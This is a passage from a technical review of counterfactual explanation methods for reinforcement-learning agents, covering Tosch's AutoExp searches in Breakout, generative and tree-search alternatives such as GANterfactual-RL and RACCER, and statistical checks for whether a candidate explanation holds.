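
Tosch asked again why StayAliveJitter aimed right rather than left. This time she removed several brick properties, which cut the list from more than 1,500 variables to fewer than 1,000, and added the straight-line distance between ball and paddle. Only two of the thirty searches finished within the new limit of six hours. One returned the paddle's position and the other the distance.

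This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, in which 23 of 30 searches using the longer list found an answer for the same behaviour within 12 hours. Halving the time limit doesn't seem enough to explain the drop. If the new searches left the agent's randomness uncontrolled, it would be fairer to compare them with the nine that succeeded under those conditions. Either way, there is no sign that removing a third of the variables helped.

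None of these searches went further back, because the agent had aimed right so early in the game that there was little earlier play to search. Tosch therefore reversed the question and asked why the agent aimed left rather than right. She used her shortest list, which had 14 variables, and the search took about five minutes.

At the shortest look-back, the search made 72 edits to nine of the variables without success. These included 20 sizes for the ball, 17 paddle speeds, nine distances and one change to the number of lives. The search then doubled the look-back, and the first edit, a new distance between ball and paddle, produced the alternative. Nine earlier changes to the distance had failed, so the extra time may be why this one worked. But setting the distance also draws a new random position for the ball or the paddle, so the tenth attempt may have succeeded by chance.

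Another problem with this answer is that the program can't change the distance without moving the ball or the paddle. The successful edit may therefore have changed the positions that Tosch had left off the list, and the test for aiming uses those positions.

### Why the searches take so long

The time for one pass through the variables is roughly

*N* × *m* × (*c* + *L*/*f*)

where *N* is the number of variables, *m* is the number of values tried for each, *c* is the fixed time per edit, *L* is the look-back in frames and *f* is the speed of the game in frames per second.

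The five-minute search gives a rough idea of these numbers. It made 73 edits in all, or one every four seconds, and tried an average of eight values per variable in its first pass. At that rate, one pass through 1,500 variables would take about 13 hours, which is longer than the 12-hour limit. Many searches may therefore have timed out before they could look further back even once. A pass through 1,000 variables would take about nine hours. (This estimate comes from a single search, and its five minutes may include time spent starting up. It also can't explain why only two narrower searches finished, since six hours should have been enough to cover about two-thirds of their list.)

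Playing the game takes up very little of the 12 hours. At Toybox's speed of 7,200 frames per second, all five passes from 3 to 48 frames would need about two and a half minutes of play. Even if a trained agent's computation made that several times longer, most of the 12 hours would go to something else. Faster games would therefore do little to shorten AutoExp's running time unless the rest of the program became faster too.

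Choosing the edits probably slows the search. Each time the program needs a new edit, it goes back through every variable it has tried, draws a value for each and checks whether that value is usable. By the thousandth variable, it may reject about a thousand draws for each new variable it opens. Tosch found that the number of edits varied widely among the searches that timed out, and suspected that searches with more decimal variables tried fewer edits. This is plausible because decimals need the extra interval check. Marking finished variables so the program could skip them would remove much of the repetition.

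The thirty searches also duplicate work because each starts with the same list. Dividing the list among them would cover it much faster, but then no two searches could return the same variable, and Tosch used such agreement as her first sign that a result was not due to chance. She recommended running more searches at once for a shorter time and trimming the list between rounds.

### Work since 2020

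Neither Tosch nor two of her Toybox co-authors, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, appear to have published a continuation of AutoExp. The entry *Emma Tosch* in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists no AutoExp paper after the dissertation; it was last updated in April 2024. The three published together in 2022, but on correcting social-network experiments for subjects who don't cooperate.

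Their related work has other aims. All three co-wrote the study of Amidar agents by Witty and colleagues, published in a journal in 2021, but it tests agents in states the researchers chose rather than searching for explanations. Clary's academic home page, *Kaleigh Clary*, describes her dissertation research on how agents can keep performing well when their environment changes without warning. The introduction to the *Toybox* code describes tools for editing states and some sample behavioural tests, but doesn't mention AutoExp. The measured results for AutoExp therefore still come from one prototype and one game.

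## Other ways to generate counterfactual scenarios

AutoExp tries its edits in a roughly random order, and most of its searches ran out of time. Other researchers have looked for faster ways to find a scene in which the agent would act differently. Some train a neural network to generate one, while others search through what could happen next. Gajcin and Dusparic found only a few such methods for reinforcement learning when they surveyed the field, and the evidence for each comes mostly from its developers.

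### Redrawing the screen

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained networks to redraw an Atari frame so that the agent would choose a different action. In one example, a Space Invaders agent is moving left and shooting. The redrawn frame has one fewer enemy and is meant to make the agent move right.

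The agent's own network has two parts. The first turns the screen into 256 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a probability for each action. The method reads and alters the 256 numbers, so it doesn't work on a black-box agent. It has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Another network tries to guess the agent's action probabilities from them, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The 16 numbers should then describe the scene without revealing what the agent will do.
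2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to rely on the probabilities for whatever in the picture bears on the agent's choice.
3. To explain a frame, the program adjusts the agent's internal numbers in small steps until the alternative action becomes likely.
4. The generator receives the new probabilities with the original 16 numbers, and draws a new frame.

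The third step minimises

‖*z* − *z*₀‖² + log(1 − π(*z*, *a*′))

where *z*₀ is a compressed version of the agent's original internal numbers, *z* is the adjusted version, and π(*z*, *a*′) is the probability of the alternative action *a*′. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the alternative becomes more likely. None of the four steps shows the finished frame to the agent to see what it does.

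Thirty people without expertise in machine learning rated the realism of 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, redrawn frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and redrawn frames was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point and there were only thirty raters, so the result is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart.

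In a second study, Olson and colleagues asked 60 people to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent was trained with its own ship hidden from it, and it scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. They then went through 20 frames with explanations, ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a tally of their ticks, and answered again. Each explanation was a redrawn frame for half the participants and, for the others, the most similar frame out of 25 million recorded ones in which the agent had acted differently.

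| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn frames | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The recorded frames were genuine, but often very different from the original, with many aliens added or the game starting again. In one, the ship had moved, which hid the fault. In the redrawn frames for the faulty agent, the ship never moved. A participant could therefore find the fault by noticing which object always stayed the same, but few faults are likely to be this easy to spot.

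### Learning from recorded choices

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) needs no access to the agent's internals, only recorded frames labelled with the action the agent chose. It uses a technique from image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone. Here, the network learns to turn a frame in which the agent goes left into one in which the agent goes right.

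The generator learns by minimising a sum of three penalties:

*L* = *L*(realism) + λ₁ *L*(action) + λ₂ *L*(return)

The realism penalty is high when a second network can distinguish the new frame from a recorded one. That network also learns to predict the agent's choices, and the action penalty is high when it doesn't predict the desired action. The return penalty measures how far the frame is from the original after the generator translates it back to the original action. This discourages changes unrelated to the action. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

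Huber and colleagues cleaned the recordings by dropping frames in which the agent had acted at random, removing duplicates, and evening out the number of frames per action. When they skipped this cleaning for one agent, the share of redrawn frames that produced the desired action fell from 59% to 45%.

They measured that share by showing the redrawn frames to the agent, and did the same for the older method:

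| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded most for eating blue ghosts | 59% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for eating power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, own ship hidden | 53% | 17% |

The Ms. Pac-Man agents had five possible actions and the Space Invaders agents had six. If the test asked for each action equally often, frames unrelated to the request would succeed about 20% and 17% of the time, respectively. For four of the five agents, then, the older method did little better than chance. The test may have put both methods at a disadvantage. These agents normally see four successive frames, but the testers showed them the same redrawn frame four times, so nothing on the screen would have appeared to move.

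Yet the older method's pictures had helped people find the faulty agent. Pictures can evidently help people even if they don't change what the agent does, so a successful user study can't replace running the agent.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the pictures helped people understand the three Ms. Pac-Man agents. They recruited 90 people online and kept 81. For each agent, participants saw five frames with the actions it chose, then picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of three points, compared with 1.18 for those who saw the older method's pictures and 1.65 for those who saw the new ones.

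The exclusions may have biased the results in favor of the new method. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at the explanations, rushed, or wrote nonsense. The group without counterfactuals had no explanations to look at and kept all 30 members, while the group shown the new method's pictures kept only 23.

Understanding an agent didn't help participants choose which one should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game, and no group did significantly better than another. Participants who saw no counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the older method. The new pictures didn't raise satisfaction either. Some participants complained about visual glitches.

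### Changing the agent's estimates

An agent may take the same action in two scenes but be much surer of it in one. In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) looked for changes to a scene that would alter any of three measures: the reward the agent expects, how strongly it favours one action over the others, and its "riskiness", the gap between the best and worst results it predicts for its possible actions. Someone assessing a self-driving car, for example, might want to check that adding jaywalkers to the scene raises the estimated risk.

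These estimates come from the agent's internals, but once someone has recorded them, the method no longer needs the agent. The method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers *z* and rebuilds the observation from it. *z* must also predict the agent's estimates. The method can then search for a counterfactual in two ways.

It can start from the nearest recorded scene with the desired estimate and blend towards it:

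*z* = (1 − α) *z*(original) + α *z*(recorded)

The program raises α from 0 and stops as soon as the predicted estimate has changed enough. Alternatively, it can work without the recorded scene, repeatedly moving *z* in whichever direction changes the predicted estimate fastest. Both versions also correct odd-looking scenes. Autoencoders tend to rebuild familiar scenes more accurately than strange ones, so the program compresses and rebuilds the new scene again, then adjusts *z* to reduce the difference between the scene and its rebuilt copy.

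Yeh and colleagues tried this in three environments, with 600 questions for each method in each. The hardest was a battle scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, where lower scores are better in the first two columns:

| Method | Difference from original | Oddness | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded scene | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
| Blending | 1,235 | 30.4 | 67% |
| Following the gradient | 83 | 33.7 | 97% |

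Generated scenes are closer to the original than real scenes are, but they look less realistic. When the autoencoder learned to reconstruct scenes and make predictions at the same time, the gradient method produced 46 anomalous scenes, compared with 107 when it learned reconstruction first and the predictors were added later. The correction step made almost no difference to the gradient method (46 anomalous scenes with it and 48 without), but it cut the number for blending from 20 to 4.

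The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the same predictor both guides the program and determines whether a question counts as answered. The program stops once the predictor gives the desired answer. Yeh and colleagues did not show the new scenes to the agent, and they left tests with people to future work.

### Why a redrawn scene can be impossible

In one of Olson and colleagues' failure cases, from the submarine game Seaquest, the redrawn frame shows the player's submarine twice. The training data had no such frame, and the game cannot produce one.

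A generator learns from images, and its training doesn't include the rule that there is only one submarine. Suppose that, for the same inputs, the submarine is on the left in half the training frames and on the right in the other half. A generator trained to minimize average squared error will draw a faint submarine in both places, because drawing a solid one on either side would give a higher average error. Penalties for unrealistic images discourage such results but can't rule them out.

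Small objects can also disappear. A bullet in Space Invaders covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the error. Olson and colleagues had to adjust the training to keep the bullets. The ball in Pong could disappear for the same reason.

Even a flawless picture lacks part of the game's state, such as the ball's speed and any hidden timers, so an experimenter can't load it into the game and play on. At most, they can find out which action the agent picks next. Explaining a behaviour that takes dozens of frames, such as missing the ball, requires a state from which the game can run.

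However, redrawn pictures could be a good source of ideas for edits. Huber and colleagues' generator takes about a hundredth of a second per picture, whereas AutoExp took around four seconds per edit in its one well-documented search. If a picture shows an alien missing, the experimenter can delete that alien in an editable version of the game and run the agent from there. This would also avoid most of AutoExp's wasted effort on bricks, but the generator would have to be trained first.

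### Searching through reachable states

RACCER generates scenes by running the game, which avoids impossible ones. It tries sequences of actions from the state in question and scores each sequence on the three measures described earlier: its length, how reliably it leads to the desired choice, and how likely the agent would be to follow it.

There are far too many sequences to try them all, so Gajcin and Dusparic use a tree search. Each point in the tree is a state and each branch an action. Starting from the original state, the program repeatedly takes the branch with the highest value of

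*Q*(*n*, *a*) + *C* √(ln *N*(*n*) / *N*(*n*, *a*))

until it reaches the edge of the tree. *Q*(*n*, *a*) is the average score of the states found so far by taking action *a* at point *n*. *N*(*n*) counts visits to that point, and *N*(*n*, *a*) counts how often the program took that branch. The second term is large for neglected branches, and the constant *C* sets how much this matters. At the edge, the program tries every action, scores the new states and updates the averages behind them. After 300 rounds it throws out every state in which the agent doesn't make the desired choice, and returns the best of the rest.

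The search requires an environment that can be run from a chosen state and an agent that can be queried. Gajcin and Dusparic describe it as working with any model, but one of its scores uses *Q*-values, the agent's internal estimates of the future reward from each action. The program converts these into probabilities with the softmax function, which can misrepresent the agent. For example, softmax converts action values of 5 and 4 into probabilities of 73% and 27%, but an agent that always takes the higher-valued action would never take the second. With a black-box agent, an experimenter could instead count how often it takes each action.

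Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small games. In one, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid trying to shoot a dragon, while trees and walls that it has chopped down can grow back. In the other, Frozen Lake, it crosses a grid where it sometimes fails to move off icy squares. The results for fully trained agents were:

| Measure | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, RACCER | Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Lake, RACCER |
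|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| States possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent makes the desired choice | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

RACCER's perfect scores are guaranteed because the game generates the states and the program discards any in which the agent doesn't choose the requested action. Its averages leave out the questions it couldn't answer. Most of those had no answer because they were about an action that a well-trained agent would never take there. RACCER missed an answer that did exist for 43 of 500 questions in the dragon game (8.6%) and 5 of 400 in Frozen Lake (1.25%, which the paper misprints as 0.0125%).

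GANterfactual-RL and RACCER both did worse on agents that had received only a tenth of the training. In the dragon game, the share of GANterfactual-RL's states that obeyed the rules dropped to 47%. In Frozen Lake, RACCER answered only 43.5% of the questions.

For the user study, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw ten explained states per agent from the dragon game, then predicted what the agent would do in ten new ones. Participants predicted correctly 76.2% of the time with RACCER's explanations and 70.9% with GANterfactual-RL's, a significant difference. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped. When participants had to choose the cheaper or the faster of two agents, 53.2% and 58.6% of choices were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the Ms. Pac-Man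 study, better understanding didn't lead to better choices.

### Why a reachable state can be far away

Playing on from a state changes many things at once. To test whether a Breakout agent would aim differently if one particular brick were gone, an experimenter with an editable game can delete that brick. A search through reachable states must continue play until the ball hits the brick, and by then the ball, the paddle and probably several other bricks have changed too. If the agent then aims elsewhere, any of these changes could be the reason.

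RACCER's search may never get that far. Three possible moves per frame give about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 moves, and 20 frames is only a third of a second of play. RACCER suits games in which a few actions make a big difference.

States that look almost the same can also be many actions apart. Two positions on either side of a wall differ by a couple of squares on the grid, but the agent has to walk round the wall or chop through it to get from one to the other.

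### A slightly different course of action

Some agents choose an amount instead of picking from a short list. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that sets insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. They look for slightly different doses that would have controlled the patient's blood sugar better. This method changes the agent's actions, and its surroundings change only as a result.

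The method measures the difference between the original doses *a* and the alternative doses *a*′ by

*D* = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *a*′ᵢ| / (|*a*ᵢ| + δ)

where the small number δ prevents division by zero. Changes count in proportion to the original dose, so cutting 0.10 units to 0.09 adds about 0.1, while cutting 0.02 to 0.01 adds about 0.5. Ideally, the program would find the smallest *D* for which the total reward *G* is higher than in the original run. That is hard to search for directly, so it maximises

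*G* − λ*D*

instead, where λ sets how much a deviation costs. It does this by training a new policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtracting λ*D* from the reward at the end of each run. One policy can then supply alternatives for a whole set of recorded runs.

Users can also specify part of the treatment in advance. If a doctor has prescribed a certain dose for blood sugar below a certain level, the program applies that dose whenever blood sugar falls below that level, and the new policy makes only the remaining decisions.

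In the worked example, an hour of treatment had a reward of 12.8, and the best alternative had a reward of 13.7 with a *D* of 1.13. At one dose every three minutes, this *D* is an average change of about 6% per dose. The alternative also followed a rule of giving 0.03 units whenever blood sugar was below 100 mg/dL.

Dong and colleagues tested the method in a diabetes simulator and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The lead author's summary for a general audience, AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), reports better runs in "over 50–80%" of test cases. Some of these improvements may be partly due to luck, because a case counts as a success if any of a fixed number of new runs beats the original, and the method doesn't hold random events fixed between runs. Where the simulator allows it, rerunning the original and alternative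 doses with the same random seeds would show whether an improvement came from the doses or from luck.

The new doses come from a new policy, so they don't explain why the original agent chose as it did. They could still help locate a fault. For example, if the better runs always had smaller doses after meals, an engineer could edit the simulated meals to find out what the original agent was responding to.

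### Working backwards from the desired action

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next if they take a given action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, added a second model that runs the other way:

- forward: P(next state | current state, action)
- reverse: P(current state | next state, action)

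The user names the action they wanted the agent to take. The forward model predicts the result of that action, and the reverse model then generates a scene that could have come before that result. This scene shows the user how the world should have looked for the agent to take that action.

Singh and colleagues trained the reverse model on the same recordings as the forward model, but in reverse order and without the rewards. They built it into DreamerV3, an existing system for training agents with world models. Someone who has only a finished black-box agent can't apply the method in this form.

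It is not obvious that this method should work. Suppose an agent fails to collect milk because the cow is missing. An accurate forward model would predict that trying to collect milk produces none, and an accurate reverse model would map that outcome back to a scene without a cow, which is where the user started. The cow appears in the explanation only if one of the models makes what would elsewhere count as an error, adding a cow because its training scenes usually had one.

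The reverse model also doesn't check that the agent would take the desired action in the scene it generates. Suppose 5% of an agent's training takes place in a rare scene, where it presses a button 90% of the time, and the rest in a common scene, where it presses the button 10% of the time. About two-thirds of its button presses happen in the common scene. If a press has the same result in both scenes, the reverse model will usually return the common one, where the agent mostly does something else. Running the agent from the generated scene would reveal this.

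Singh and colleagues tested the explanations on 70 people. They trained four agents to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world with odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Each agent trained in a fixed environment. The researchers then moved, removed or blocked an object, recorded the agent's mistakes, and asked participants what had changed. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 participants also saw the reverse model's picture beside each snapshot.

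| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| **All four** | **65%** | **27%** |

Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. People with the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

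These are large effects, but the task was close to a spot-the-difference puzzle. Each agent had trained in only one unchanging world, so the reverse model's pictures would mostly show that world before anyone changed it. The other participants had no such picture. Giving them an ordinary frame saved from training would have shown whether the reverse model helps more than a saved frame does. The method would be more valuable for agents trained in varied surroundings, where no single frame can serve as the "before" picture, but the reverse model could also go wrong in more ways there.

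### Choosing a method

For a black-box agent in an editable environment, the most promising combination is probably to use a generator trained on recordings to suggest changes, then test them by editing the state and rerunning the agent. The other methods are better suited to different questions or kinds of access.

| Question | Method | Access to the agent | Access to the environment | Main thing to check |
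|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which change to the surroundings would alter this behaviour? | Edit and rerun, as AutoExp does | Can run it | Can edit and rerun it | Whether the effect comes from the agent or the game |
| What might the screen look like if the agent chose another action? | Image translation (GANterfactual-RL) | Recorded choices | Recorded frames | Whether the agent does change its action, and whether the scene is possible |
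| The same, with the agent's network open to inspection | Redrawing from the agent's internal numbers | Internal layers | Recorded frames | The same, more urgently |
| What would make the agent surer, or raise its estimate of the risk? | Autoencoder that also predicts the agent's estimates | Recorded internal estimates | Recorded observations | Whether the agent's own estimate changes |
| What could happen next that would lead the agent to choose differently? | Tree search (RACCER) | Can query it; also uses *Q*-values | Can run it from a chosen state | Which of the many differences matters |
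| Which slightly different actions would have worked better? | Training a new policy that stays close to the old actions | Recorded actions | Can run it | Whether the improvement is luck |
| What did the surroundings usually look like when the agent took the desired action? | Reverse world model | Training data and world model | Recorded observations | Whether the agent takes that action in the generated scene |

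## Checking whether a candidate explanation holds

When AutoExp stops, it returns an edited state from which the agent produced the alternative behaviour once. One successful rerun isn't enough to show that the edit caused the change. The agent may instead have made a different random move, or the game may have produced the alternative whatever the agent did.

Statisticians separate exploratory analysis, which searches data for hypotheses, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis on data that wasn't used to form it. A candidate explanation likewise has to be tested on new runs. The run that produced it can't count as evidence for it, because the program would have discarded the edit if that run had turned out differently.

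### How often a search finds something that isn't there

Suppose an agent occasionally moves at random, and in 1% of reruns a random move is enough to change the observed behaviour to the alternative. If a program tries 300 edits that have no effect of their own, rerunning the agent once for each, the chance that the behaviour never changes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The search therefore has about a 95% chance of producing at least one false explanation.

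| Useless edits tried | Random flips in 0.1% of reruns | In 1% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,500 | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A program that stops at its first success will return the false explanation. At a flip rate of 1%, a false explanation appears after 100 useless edits on average, so a more thorough search is more likely to return one, unless it finds a real explanation first.

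Fixing the seeds prevents such flips if it fixes all the randomness. But a result from one seed may not hold for others. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from a physics puzzle with a catapult. Under one seed, removing a deflector makes the solution fail and shrinking a ball doesn't, while under another seed the reverse is true. The two seeds have different solutions, which rely on different objects.

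A quick way to screen candidates is to repeat each edit under ten new seeds and keep it if the alternative appears at least twice. If random flips occur in 1% of reruns, an edit with no effect passes this screen about 0.4% of the time, while an edit that works in 40% of runs passes about 95% of the time. The screen is much less useful when the alternative is already common. If it appears in 10% of unedited runs, about a quarter of edits with no effect will pass, so the experimenter needs to know this rate.

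### How many reruns are enough

To check whether the outcome could have changed by chance, the experimenter restores the original state, changes nothing, and runs the agent under fresh seeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a control of this kind for language-model agents, replaying the agent's own action with fresh samples so that a lucky recovery doesn't count as a repair.

The number of runs depends on how different the two rates are. Let *p*₁ be the rate of the alternative with the edit, *p*₂ the rate without it, and *p̄* their average. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is

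*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the edit does nothing, about one experiment in twenty will still show a significant difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the rates really are *p*₁ and *p*₂, four experiments in five will detect the difference. For rates of 40% and 10%, the formula gives 31.5, which rounds up to 32 runs with the edit and 32 without.

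| Rate without the edit | Rate with the edit | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 40% | 32 |
| 10% | 60% | 14 |

This check takes little time compared with a search that may have lasted 12 hours, so there is little reason to skip it. Even at four seconds per rerun, the rate in AutoExp's five-minute search, 64 reruns would take about four minutes.

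Using the same seeds in both conditions can make the comparison more sensitive. Each seed gives a pair of runs, and the experimenter looks at the pairs whose outcomes differ. An edit with no effect should be as likely to switch a run away from the alternative as to it. If ten seeds switch to the alternative and none switches away, the probability of a split that uneven, in either direction, arising by chance is about 0.2%.

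Testing many candidates brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because useless ones can pass by chance. If an experimenter tests 20 useless edits at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 edits would have to pass at 0.25%. Corrections like this can make a big difference. When Canale and Soulis compared 13 models in 78 pairs, none of the differences remained significant after correction.

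A program can also confirm a candidate explanation. *CAMO* (2026), a system for finding causes in simulated societies of language-model agents, runs paired simulations with other randomness held fixed and accepts a causal link only if the effect is consistent across several configurations.

### Four candidates on a hundred seeds

Tosch followed up only those candidates that more than one search had returned. Her one published check concerns StayAliveJitter, the scripted agent that keeps its paddle under the ball but sometimes moves at random. She had asked why it aimed right rather than left, and four searches had answered with a new paddle position. For each of the four, she ran the original and edited states under 100 seeds:

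| Paddle moved | Aims left, before → after | Aims right, before → after | Aims up, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 128 to 139.8 | 0% → 6% | 5% → 0% | 60% → 5% |
| from 8 to 23.8 | 0% → 56% | 19% → 0% | 55% → 0% |
| from 224 to 240.3 | 0% → 91% | 11% → 0% | 56% → 0% |
| from 100 to 136 | 0% → 60% | 16% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

In the last three rows, the edit clearly makes aiming left more common. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 0 to 56 or more runs out of 100.

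The top row is much weaker. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 3% for a difference as large as 0 against 6. That passes at the 5% level but not after a correction for four tests. Even if the effect is real, the edit failed to make the agent aim left in 94 runs out of 100. The search happened to try it under a seed where it worked. (It also passes Tosch's weak definition, since 6% is more than the 5% of unedited runs in which the agent aimed right.)

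But the same edit reduced aiming up from 60% to 5%, and in 89% of the edited runs the agent met none of the three definitions of aiming. If Tosch had checked only whether the behaviour changed, the edit would have looked very successful, but it is a poor answer to "why right rather than left?" The paddle moved less here than in the other three cases and may not have moved far enough. Tosch could have tested this by moving it a few positions further.

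The control runs also cast doubt on the question "why did the agent aim right?" From the original states, it aimed right in only 5% to 19% of runs, and in three of the four cases it usually aimed up. Part of the answer is therefore that the agent got an unusual set of random moves. A search that starts from one recording can't reveal this, but rerunning the unedited state first would have.

### Where the effect comes from

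A change can pass every statistical test and still explain nothing about the agent. Tosch ranks explanations in four types, from least to most useful:

- **Randomness.** The agent or the game made a different random choice, and the edit was irrelevant.
- **The environment's rules.** The edit produces the alternative through the game's own mechanics. If the program puts the ball directly above the centre of the paddle, a miss becomes a hit.
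- **The definition of the outcome.** The edit changes a value that the yes-or-no test reads.
- **The agent's policy.** The edit changes something that the agent uses to decide what to do and that the test doesn't read.

Tosch proposed comparing edited and unedited runs to catch randomness, but she had no routine way to separate the other three. One could make the edit and then replay the agent's original actions instead of letting it choose new ones. If the alternative still appears, the agent didn't need to respond to the edit.

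| Source of the effect | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Compare edited and unedited runs under fresh seeds | The alternative is about as common without the edit |
| Environment's rules | Make the edit and replay the original actions | The alternative still appears, even under a test that doesn't read the edited value |
| Definition of the outcome | Repeat that replay with a different test of the same behaviour | The alternative appears under the old test but not the new one |
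| Agent's policy | Make the edit and let the agent choose | The alternative appears reliably, but not when the original actions are replayed |

Tosch's four paddle edits show how this might work. All four moved the paddle to the right, which leaves the ball nearer the paddle's left end. The test counts the agent as aiming left if the ball stays over the left third of the paddle. The agent then ran for only three frames, which gave it little time to react, so replaying its original three actions would probably have produced the same result. A different test could record which way the ball travels after it next hits the paddle. If the agent recentres the paddle before then, the ball will bounce much as it would have without the edit, and the apparent change of aim came only from how the first test defined aiming.

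Some effects have more than one source. Changing the ball's height can alter where it comes down, and StayAliveJitter will follow it there. Replaying the original actions would leave the paddle in the wrong place, so the check would indicate that the policy caused the effect. In a sense that is right, but the agent responded to the ball's new horizontal position, not to its height. To separate the influence of height from that of horizontal position, the experimenter could change the height while forcing the ball to keep its original horizontal path.

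Tosch's fourth type is also narrower than its name suggests. StayAlive moves left because the ball is to the left of the paddle, which is a fully satisfactory explanation of its policy. But if the test uses those two positions, Tosch classifies the explanation under the definition of the outcome. The way the test is written can therefore put a true explanation of the policy in the wrong category.

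That overlap is one reason her search found almost no explanations of the fourth type. StayAlive and its two variants use little besides the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle, which most of her tests also use. Target uses other things, such as the arrangement of the bricks, but the search missed them. Tosch concluded that none of her scripted agents was suitable for finding this type of explanation. The trained agents might have been suitable, but nobody knows their rules, so there was no known answer to check the search's results against.

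She recommended designing agents and tests together, so that only an explanation of the policy would be correct. For example, an agent might follow the ball normally but stay still whenever the top row is red. Colour affects neither the ball's path nor a test for hits and misses, so a search that consistently returned the colour of the top row, even under new seeds, would have found part of the policy. It seems a pity that the prototype was never tested this way.

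An explanation of the policy should also predict what the agent will do after edits that nobody has tried. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to explanations of language models. In Breakout, "the agent stays still when the top row is red" makes a prediction for every position of the ball, while "recolouring brick 12 worked at frame 500" makes hardly any predictions.

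### DeepMind's method

Déletang and colleagues start from the other end, with a hypothesis that a person proposes. Their method has three parts.

The *simulator*, described earlier, can rewind a run and branch off from it. The analyst uses it first to explore and later to collect many rollouts.

The *causal model* lists the variables that might matter and which can affect which others. Each variable is a function of its causes and random noise. The model has to include every hypothesis the analyst wants to test.

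The *queries* are probabilities calculated from the model, such as how often the agent would go left if someone placed the reward there. To answer a query containing "do", the analyst replaces the function for the variable in the "do" with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. Déletang and colleagues advise checking the answers in the simulator.

They estimate the model's unknown probabilities by counting rollouts, starting from a flat prior. For a choice between two outcomes, this amounts to adding one imaginary run of each. If an outcome occurs in *k* of *n* runs, the estimate is

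(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

An agent that goes left in 250 runs out of 250 therefore gets 251/252, or 0.996, not 1. This probably explains why 0.996 appears so often in the results, where it may mean only that the agent never failed. An intervention can create a situation that the agent and environment would never produce on their own. The analyst then has to run new rollouts from that situation to estimate what happens next.

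### The grass-and-sand maze

The maze introduced earlier is shaped like a T, with a reward at the end of one arm. During agent A's training, the type of floor always matched the side the reward was on. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. The model has a hidden common cause *C* that sets both the reward's location *R* and the floor *F*, and both of these may affect *T*, the end of the maze that the agent chooses:

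*C* → *R* → *T* and *C* → *F* → *T*

For an analyst who only watches, the probability of going left when the reward is on the left is

P(*T* = left | *R* = left) = Σ P(*T* = left | *F*, *R* = left) × P(*F* | *R* = left)

where the sum runs over the two floors. Only one floor ever occurs with a reward on the left, so the other contributes nothing. If the analyst places the reward on the left, the floor no longer depends on where the reward is:

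P(*T* = left | do(*R* = left)) = Σ P(*T* = left | *F*, *R* = left) × P(*F*)

Now both floors count. Déletang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,000 rollouts:

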